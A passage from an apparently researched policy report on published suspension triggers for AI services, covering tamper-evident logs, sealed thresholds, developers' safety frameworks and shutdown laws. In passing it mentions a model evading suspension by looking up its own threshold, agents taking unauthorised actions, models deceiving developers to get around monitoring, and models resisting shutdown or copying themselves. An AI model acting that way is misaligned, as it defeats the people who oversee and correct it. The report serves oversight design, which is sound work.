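A reader can use a different proof to check that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the company adds three more items. The first four still form the left half of the tree, with k at the top, and the three new ones form the right half, with l at the top. The new root is the hash of k and l together. The company sends l, and a reader who saved k hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the new root. If the company had rewritten item 1 to make it look as if the threshold had always been three,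 the left half would no longer produce k. The company would then have to find a false l that, when hashed with k, still matched the new root, and a good hash function makes that infeasible.

This proof is so short because the old log had four items, a power of two. Proving that a log grew from three items to seven takes four hashes. The reader uses c and g to rebuild the old root, then adds d and l to compute the new one. For a log that has grown to n items, the proof needs at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up, so 1,024 items need at most eleven.

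Much of this is unnecessary for a single company. Thirty triggers would fit in a short document, and any reader could save all of it and recompute the root. Short proofs become useful if many providers share a log or if there are thousands of activation records. The signed root is valuable even for a small registry, because the company can't disown it. If the company claims in June that the threshold was always three, a customer who has January's signed root, a copy of item 1 and its proof can show that version 1 was in the log.

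Certificate Transparency also relies on pressure from browsers, which a registry would lack. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. No software will reject a suspension rule that a company follows but never publishes. Customers' contracts could put some pressure on companies to publish by treating a change to a trigger as valid only once it is in the log. That would also prevent a company from backdating a looser threshold after an incident.

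### One log for the regulator, another for customers

An operator could keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Entry 7 might require suspension after one case in the regulator's log and after ten in the customers' log. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so every reader's checks would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can do this. They conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted party, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

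Readers could discover the deception by comparing roots, because one log can't have two different roots for the same number of items. The company's signature on both would be strong evidence that it had shown readers different logs. But a hospital and a regulator are unlikely to contact each other every week to compare 64-character roots.

Witnesses can compare roots for readers. A witness is an independent organisation, perhaps a university or a customers' association, that keeps a copy of the last root it signed. When the company presents a new root, the witness asks for proof that the new log extends the old one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

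The number of signatures required depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Any two accepted roots must then have at least one witness in common (3 + 3 − 5 = 1), so a company needs to corrupt only one witness to get two logs accepted. If readers require four signatures, the overlap is at least three witnesses, and the company has to corrupt all of them. But two witnesses with broken servers can then hold up every update. Triggers shouldn't change often, so the stricter rule seems worth the occasional delay. An actual suspension shouldn't wait for signatures, though, because the log can record it afterwards.

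Witnesses check only that the history is intact. They would sign a root containing an absurd threshold as readily as any other.

### Sealed entries

Some triggers may be too sensitive to publish. In March 2025, Anthropic had a confidential list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It planned to keep the list up to date and share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If Anthropic had shortened the list the day before a launch, the public would have had no way of knowing. The list governed extra protections, not suspensions, but the same problem would arise with a confidential list of suspension triggers.

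A company can let the public detect such a change without revealing the list. It writes the trigger, generates a long random value r, and publishes

C = H(r, text),

where H is the hash function. Later it publishes r and the text, and anyone can hash them together and check that the result is C.

The random value r prevents attackers from guessing the threshold. They will know the standard wording of an entry, so without r they could hash the text with each threshold from one to a thousand and see which result matched. An ordinary laptop could do that in well under a second.

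An invented sealed entry might read:

> Entry 12, version 1, is in force from 1 May. If customers use the assistant to break into outside computer systems more often than a sealed limit allows, the company takes it offline for everyone within four hours. The hash of the limit combined with a random value is 9f3c…e2. The company will reveal the limit and the random value within 30 days of any suspension under this entry, and in any case within a year.

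When the company reveals the limit, readers can confirm only that it is the one the company sealed. The limit might still be very high, such as 10,000 break-ins a day. The company might also refuse to reveal it, or claim to have lost the random value.

A company could seal five entries for the same hazard, with limits of 3, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000, and later reveal only the one that makes its conduct look right. The registry should allow only one sealed limit for each hazard and give every sealed entry a public number and a reveal date. Customers could then see when a reveal was overdue and treat it as a broken promise.

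Somebody outside the company should read the sealed text in the meantime. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which periodically describe the dangers its models pose, offer a partial precedent. Anthropic may redact them for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or for public safety, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. When outside reviewers examine a report, they also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether the hidden material affects any of their disagreements with the company.

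The policy requires this review only either when a report covers highly capable models and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, asks for one. Reviewing a sealed trigger would take far less work than reviewing a whole report, so a registry could require a review of every sealed trigger.

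An attacker who has been counting break-ins will have a fair idea of the sealed limit once the service goes down. After a suspension, the company may as well reveal that limit and seal a new one.

### What is worth hiding?

Anthropic redacts its public Roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Publishing thresholds raises the same concern. A patient group that knew entry 7 requires three cases in seven days could stop at two a week and carry out about a hundred break-ins a year without causing a suspension. The group would run some risk, because other people's break-ins count towards the same total.

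A public threshold could also help someone cause a suspension on purpose. A competitor or an extortionist could open an account, steer the assistant into three outside systems, and get it suspended for every customer. They could learn from the published entry how much work this required and how soon the outage would begin.

Keeping the limit secret protects much better against people who try to stay below it than against people who try to force a suspension. Those trying to stay below it have to be cautious, because one break-in too many would lose them the tool, while those trying to exceed it can carry on until the service stops. A better defence against deliberate suspensions is for the company to cut off the accounts responsible first, and suspend the whole service only when cases come from accounts with no apparent connection. A saboteur could open several accounts, but that costs money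 and leaves traces. Cutting off accounts first would be a poor defence if the model itself were at fault, because the company would lose time blaming customers.

For many hazards, nobody would exploit a published threshold. For example, if a faulty update sends customers one another's answers, publishing the threshold won't make the fault worse. AI agents are harder to handle because they can search the web, and a model trying to avoid suspension could in principle look up its own threshold.

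McKernon and colleagues would keep their whole registry confidential, which is much more secrecy than these dangers require. Customers need to know the hazard, the action, the deadline, the fallback and the condition for return, and attackers gain relatively little from most of these. The threshold and monitoring details are more sensitive. The detection rate is the hardest field to settle, because customers need it but attackers could use it to estimate how often they would go undetected. One compromise is to publish a rough range, such as "between a quarter and a half", and give the exact estimate to an outside reviewer.

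Publication should be the default, and a company that wants to seal a field should have to justify it to that reviewer. Otherwise the company can use security as an excuse to hide a limit so high that the service would never reach it.

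## What stopping conditions do AI developers publish now?

Most of the stopping conditions that AI developers publish restrict the training or launch of a model. Hardly any require a company to take down a service that people already use. Companies set out these conditions in their safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents, but some laws now require large developers to publish one.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to choose thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

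Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them, so these conditions are less strict than they sound. It is also unclear whether "deploy" means launching a model or keeping it in service. METR's *Common Elements* has separate headings for halting development plans and halting deployment plans, and the word "plans" is accurate because nearly all of these conditions concern a company's next step.

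### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI won't release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

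*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI sets no level of assurance for these safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a little harsh, since OpenAI would clearly break its word if it launched such a model with no safeguards. But readers can't tell whether "sufficiently" means stopping nine attacks in ten or 999 in 1,000.

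A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, since the framework elsewhere requires adequate safeguards during development too, but the condition for resuming should be unambiguous.

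The framework is also unclear about what to do when it is uncertain whether a model has reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in early August the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The framework requires extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical and a halt when the model does, but "cannot rule out" falls between the two. The thirty-minute rule that OpenAI announced eleven days later handles such cases much better, because uncertainty leads to a pause.

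Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, partly to cover training and deployment together.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* takes a similar approach. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the case before general release. Google DeepMind allows for updating the safeguards afterwards but does not promise to withdraw a model if the safeguards fail. It also warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

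### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once made a firmer promise. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) committed the company to pause training or delay new releases whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required protections in place.

That version also automatically required stricter protections for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this requirement with a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for the stricter protections.

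In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model already in use turned out to need stronger protections than it had, Anthropic would try interim measures. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until the protections were ready. This policy gave conditions for both withdrawing a model and restoring it, and is probably the closest a leading developer has come to a registry entry for a running service. But it had no fixed deadline, and Anthropic expected to withdraw models this way only rarely.

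In version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The current version, 3.4, also has no equivalent of the old withdrawal clause.

The remaining commitments depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is automating research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, the doubled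 rate is equivalent to about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in versions 3.1 and 3.4 and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have comparable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it and won't necessarily delay anything.

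None of these conditions requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic left this gap deliberately because it thinks pausing alone in that situation would do harm. If its case for going ahead then rests largely on the risks that other companies are already creating, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its Risk Report. They can object, but the policy doesn't require them to.

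Anthropic's promise to wait while it is in the lead also ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant. A competitor's progress could therefore end the delay even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before.

OpenAI also has a competitor clause. It may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

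In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate. The current version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it. This freedom does not count as a trigger because no event obliges the company to use it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this condition had been met, because they can't observe what a company believes.

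The main conditions now in print are as follows:

| Condition | Action | Who decides | When the company may resume | Does it cover a running service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: a model reaches High | Withholds the release | Chief executive or delegate | When safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Only a review if safeguards fail |
| OpenAI: a model reaches Critical | Halts further development | Chief executive or delegate | When it has specified adequate safeguards | Not stated |
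| Anthropic: it has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delays development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When it has a strong safety argument, or loses its lead | No |
| Anthropic: all close competitors have strong safety measures | Delays development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When it matches them | No |
| Google DeepMind: a model reaches a critical capability level | Withholds general release | Internal governance body | When that body approves the safety case | Safeguards may change |
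| Seoul commitments: no safeguards can keep risks below the company's threshold | Does not develop or deploy the model | Each company | When risks stay below the threshold | Unclear |

### What happens after launch

None of these conditions sets a deadline in hours or days. A condition on launch hardly needs one, because the model stays unreleased if the company does nothing, but harm from a running service can continue until the company acts.

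Suppose OpenAI confirmed that a released coding assistant had broken into three outside systems in a week, the event in entry 7. OpenAI has promised that if this suggested its safeguards weren't working, it would check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient. It also has an urgent procedure for risks that develop quickly, in which the head of the advisory group works with company leaders on an immediate response "as needed". OpenAI could take the assistant offline under either provision, but neither requires it to.

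Three minor break-ins would probably fall outside the framework anyway, because they fall far short of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy also covers only catastrophic risks. Many of the faults that would make a provider suddenly withdraw a service, such as leaks of customer data, are far too small for either document to cover.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. But it does not specify what happens to a running model if it concludes that the benefits don't justify the risks. It also promises extra analyses between reports when it has a new model that is significantly more capable or more dangerous, but a newly discovered fault in an old model doesn't require one.

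xAI's clause on temporary shutdowns is a partial exception because it concerns a service in operation, but its use of the word "may" means the company is not required to act.

OpenAI doesn't believe that testing before release can settle how dangerous a model is, which weakens the case for concentrating on launch. Its framework treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better ways to get results from it. The framework requires a new assessment when a significant change, such as a major new feature, makes the old one out of date. But users can discover a dangerous new technique without OpenAI changing anything, and for that case the framework provides for reassessing the tests as needed.

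OpenAI evidently has the technical means to stop a service. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the jobs get no further output. OpenAI said that its separate infrastructure for serving customers already had ways to take models down "when required", but a registry would have to specify when that is.

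*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the newest voluntary agreement, which Donald Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could help a company notice that something is wrong, but the agreement doesn't appear to specify when to turn a service off.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

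Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Developers with weak protections would carry on and set the pace of development, while the careful developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic described in more detail what a useful pause would require. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic considered such checks difficult because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

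It was also hard to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a promise to act at a threshold means much less if the company can't tell. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

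Anthropic rewrote the policy when it was close to crossing one of the policy's thresholds. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Avoiding that work was probably not the motive, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

A better objection is that people had relied on the promise. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that Anthropic asks new recruits to name that practice to the companies they turned down. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic gained staff from it and then withdrew it, and the staff couldn't get back the jobs they had declined. Politicians who saw voluntary promises as a reason to hold off on regulation would have a similar complaint.

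Later promises may also be less credible. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but delaying then would mean giving up an advantage over its competitors, and it has already dropped a firmer promise because of a situation that had not yet arisen.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic staff member Karnofsky (2026) replies that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The warning makes the charge of bad faith less convincing, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

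Williams and Freund lean towards supporting Anthropic's change. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. They value the new roadmaps and Risk Reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Their main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate.

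The honesty argument works only if Anthropic would have broken its promise. That seems quite likely for a long halt in training while competitors pulled ahead, but much less likely for a short one. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has paused some of its work more than once. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, including unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model. OpenAI also paused some training that summer, so this pause did not show whether Anthropic would stop alone. Scripps News reported that Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models in November. Anthropic could presumably have kept a promise to pause for a few weeks, at least while a main competitor was pausing too.

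The case for dropping the withdrawal clause is even weaker. Taking one faulty model offline costs money, and some customers will move to a competitor whose model may be no safer. But research need not stop, and an older model can serve many customers in the meantime. Competitors can check whether a public service is offline by trying to use it, without inspectors, so the difficulty of verifying a pause in training barely applies.

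A better reason for dropping the clause is that Anthropic was struggling to assess the capability thresholds it depended on. The company could have replaced those thresholds with events that are easier to recognise, such as confirmed break-ins. A promise limited to those events would also pass Williams and Freund's test, since Anthropic could realistically keep it.

Anthropic's next policy document may not cover the conditions for suspending AI services. The company plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic says policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research.

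### What commercial terms allow

Developers' commercial terms cover services already in use, but they allow the developer to suspend access without requiring it to do so. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use allow it to suspend a person's access if they break its rules, if their use of the service could cause risk or harm to anyone, or if the law requires it. OpenAI may also discontinue a service altogether, but it promises advance notice and a refund for anything customers have paid for but not used.

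Under its commercial terms as of 2025, Anthropic may suspend a business customer's access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the service or an attack on it, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the cause is gone.

These terms contain some of the fields that the safety frameworks lack, including notice to customers and a rough condition for resuming service. But under the suspension clause Anthropic only "may" suspend service, so if it discovered an attack on the service and decided to stay online, a customer harmed as a result would struggle to call that a breach.

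Even so, the terms would make it easier to adopt a registry. A provider that already has the right to suspend a service during an attack needs no new permission from its customers. It would only have to promise to use that right within a stated time after a few named events. Its lawyers might well object, because customers, who can already complain about a suspension, could then also complain if the provider failed to suspend the service.

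## What does the law require, and who can order a stop?

A law on stopping AI services can create three separate duties: to publish the conditions for a stop, to be able to stop, and to obey an order to stop. The first would require the company behind entry 7 to publish its rule about three break-ins in seven days. The second would require it to keep a working way to take the coding assistant offline. Under the third, an official could order the assistant offline after a single break-in, even if the company had never written entry 7.

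These duties depend on one another. An official's order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out, and a company that can easily shut down its service may never choose to do so. By December 2026 several laws covered one or two of the three duties, but none of those described below required a provider to publish the conditions for suspending a running service.

### Seven laws out of forty

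Perez found seven binding stop requirements among forty AI governance instruments. The count includes any provision that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a built-in ability to halt.

That count understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires an operator to end a conversation. Another twelve are international agreements, technical standards and company policies, most of which couldn't bind a company. Almost half of the other fifteen, which are all national or regional, have a binding stop requirement.

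The seven laws differ a great deal in what sets off a stop:

| Law | What sets off a stop | Who must act, or may order it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | A system presents a risk or breaks the Act; for general-purpose models, the European Commission considers a stop necessary | The organisation using the system, its provider, national authorities or the Commission |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident | Developers and providers must act; state agencies may order a suspension or recall |
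| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | An investigation finds a breach of the Act's safety duties | The Minister of Science and ICT |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content; for the whole service, a serious case or a refusal to correct | The provider must stop the content; regulators may suspend the service |
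| China, measures on human-like AI services (2026) | A major security threat, a serious violation or a refusal to correct | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it to stop |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated | The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours |

The Californian law on labels comes closest to a registry entry. It specifies an event that is fairly easy to recognise, a deadline in hours and a company that has to act. But the deadline runs from when the provider discovers the change, so a provider can avoid the duty by not checking. Revoking the licence also leaves the system available to everyone except that licensee.

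In Korea, a provider that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the minister can only recommend that providers prepare the means to shut down. A provider that never built a shutdown mechanism might argue that lacking one is good cause. Perez also doubts that the power to request a shutdown would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across every central agency with no dedicated body behind it.

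Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must act, and the state can step in without waiting for them to fail. The Chinese measures mainly control information, but the 2026 measures also require a provider that stops a service because of a security threat to keep the records needed to reconstruct the fault.

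To make stopping possible, the law most needs to supply legal authority for some AI systems and technical means for others. Perez used two language models, with some checking by hand, to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, a stop was possible in principle but nobody stopped the system, because either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For systems acting largely on their own, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

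The overall figure depends heavily on Perez's choice to treat the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, though filtering such content reliably is also technically difficult. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The figures are therefore weak evidence about coding assistants, but they suggest that giving officials more power won't be enough for systems that act on their own.

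### Europe's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button.

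Article 26(5) covers the organisation using the system. For example, if an employer has reason to consider that its screening software, used as instructed, may endanger applicants' fundamental rights, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities, while other employers carry on using the software. Perez objects that the regulated party decides whether it has reached the threshold. This is a weakness, but the article's wording, "reason to consider", is stricter than leaving the decision to the employer, because an authority could later show that the employer had good reason to stop and ignored it.

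National authorities have three further powers:

- Under Article 79, if a risky system breaks the Act, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, they can do so themselves.
- Under Article 82, they can demand changes to a high-risk system that obeys the Act but is still dangerous.
- Under Article 83, they can restrict or recall a high-risk system over persistent formal failings, such as missing technical documentation.

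The Act defines recall to include disabling a system that organisations already use, so these powers can apply to a running service. But they are slow. Article 79 allows up to 15 working days unless an authority sets a shorter period, while entry 7 allows four hours.

The duty to act can also fall on a company that does not run the model. A business that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system normally takes over the provider's duties, even though the original developer may still be running the model. The developer must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these obligations are mainly about proving compliance. The business with the duty to disable the system may therefore have to ask the developer to do it.

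Most of this doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its duties on high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, providers don't have to build the stop button and employers don't have to suspend their screening software. National authorities presumably have little use for their powers over high-risk systems either, since they can't yet enforce the main duties.

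Entry 7's coding assistant would probably never count as high-risk, but the general-purpose model underneath it falls under a different part of the Act. Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the July amendment expanded its AI Office's enforcement powers.

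The Commission may use Article 93 where it considers this necessary and appropriate. Neither a provider nor its customers can tell from that standard how many break-ins would lead the Commission to act.

### What Europeans can read

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose models, commits signatories to withdrawing a model whose risks are unacceptable (Measure 4.2) and to specifying in advance what risks they will accept. They must notify the AI Office of their full safety framework but promise to publish only a summary, and only "as necessary". The code could therefore lead a company to write fairly precise stopping conditions that its customers never see.

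The Act also provides for a public database of stand-alone high-risk systems. Providers must record whether each system is on the market or in service, is no longer on the market or in service, or has been recalled. This status field is the closest thing in European law to a public activation record, but it has no option for a temporary suspension, and providers don't have to record the reason for a recall.

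Providers must also upload their instructions for use, which have to describe human oversight measures. A reader may therefore learn how to stop a hiring system but not the conditions under which its provider would stop it. General-purpose models aren't in the database, and police and border-control systems go into a section that the public can't see. Because of the delay, the database will probably have few entries before the end of 2027.

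### California and New York make developers publish a framework

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring developers to publish stopping conditions. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to a California Assembly analysis of existing law.

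The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before it launches a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- decides when to update the framework.

A company could list suspension triggers under the third item, but a statement that a committee will meet and consider appropriate action would probably satisfy the law equally well.

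The statute requires a company to comply with its own framework. If a company put entry 7 in its framework and then left the assistant online after the third case, it would be breaking the law as well as its own commitment. The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it isn't clear whether ignoring entry 7 for ten days would count as one violation or ten.

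Enforcing whatever companies choose to write in their frameworks rewards vague writing. The Attorney General can easily check whether a company followed a rule like "three cases in seven days", but has almost nothing to check if the company wrote "we will respond as appropriate". The legislature could fix this by prescribing what a framework must contain, including a trigger, a deadline and a condition for return.

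Of the measures discussed here, California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring a registry by law. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to describe in advance the conditions for one. According to Perez, it would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

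SB 53 handles changes to a framework reasonably well, because it requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company can make the change first, so it could raise entry 7's threshold on 1 March and tell no one until 31 March. The law also doesn't require the company to show the old and new wording side by side.

The law lets a company redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules could cover a sealed threshold, although the law doesn't require the company to reveal it later.

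New York's RAISE Act is similar. Perez notes that in March 2026 the state replaced the version it had enacted in December, and that the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and justify material changes to it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Neither law lets the official who receives the report order the developer to take the model offline.

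### California's proposed shutdown power

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would fill this gap. They include state safety standards, independent testing, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with advice from four outside experts.

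UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the power would work:

1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk of losing human control.
2. Their order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
3. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
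4. They would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.
5. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

This is a much better procedure than the export-control directive the US government used against Anthropic in June. It covers evidence, authority, action and the conditions for return, but only loosely. Its condition for return, "the imminent danger has passed", is far easier to dispute than a requirement for 1,000 clean attempts by an outside tester.

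The least-restrictive rule would matter most to customers. If the coding assistant were attacking power companies over the internet, officials might be able to remove the danger by cutting its network access, while hospitals could still use it to write code. But officials could choose this only if they knew it was possible and the company had a tested way to do it.

The report therefore pairs the power to order a stop with a duty on developers to be able to carry it out. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic news article. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would test the plans regularly, and would also check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

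The main objection concerns the trigger. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for risk managers, argues that an "emergency" is a matter of judgment, not measurement, so officials will have to decide under pressure what it means. This would be hard to avoid entirely, but the state could publish a few examples of compelling evidence, such as a confirmed attack on a water system that the developer has failed to stop within an hour. Officials could still act in other cases but would have to explain their decision afterwards.

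If an order takes effect immediately and officials have misread the evidence, customers lose the service before any judge has reviewed the order. But if the order had to wait for a court, a dangerous model might run for days. Acting first seems right when a catastrophe is imminent, provided that a judge can hear the case within a day or so.

Even a perfect stop order might fail. Al Bayan reports that the authors acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. This problem is worst with open-weight models.

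The proposed power wouldn't replace a provider's own triggers. CalMatters reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk. California law currently sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, far above anything in entry 7. A published trigger could still help officials in a larger emergency, because a company that had ignored its own rule would struggle to claim it had the situation under control.

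In early December the report's recommendations had no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic endorsed the report more narrowly, welcoming it for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

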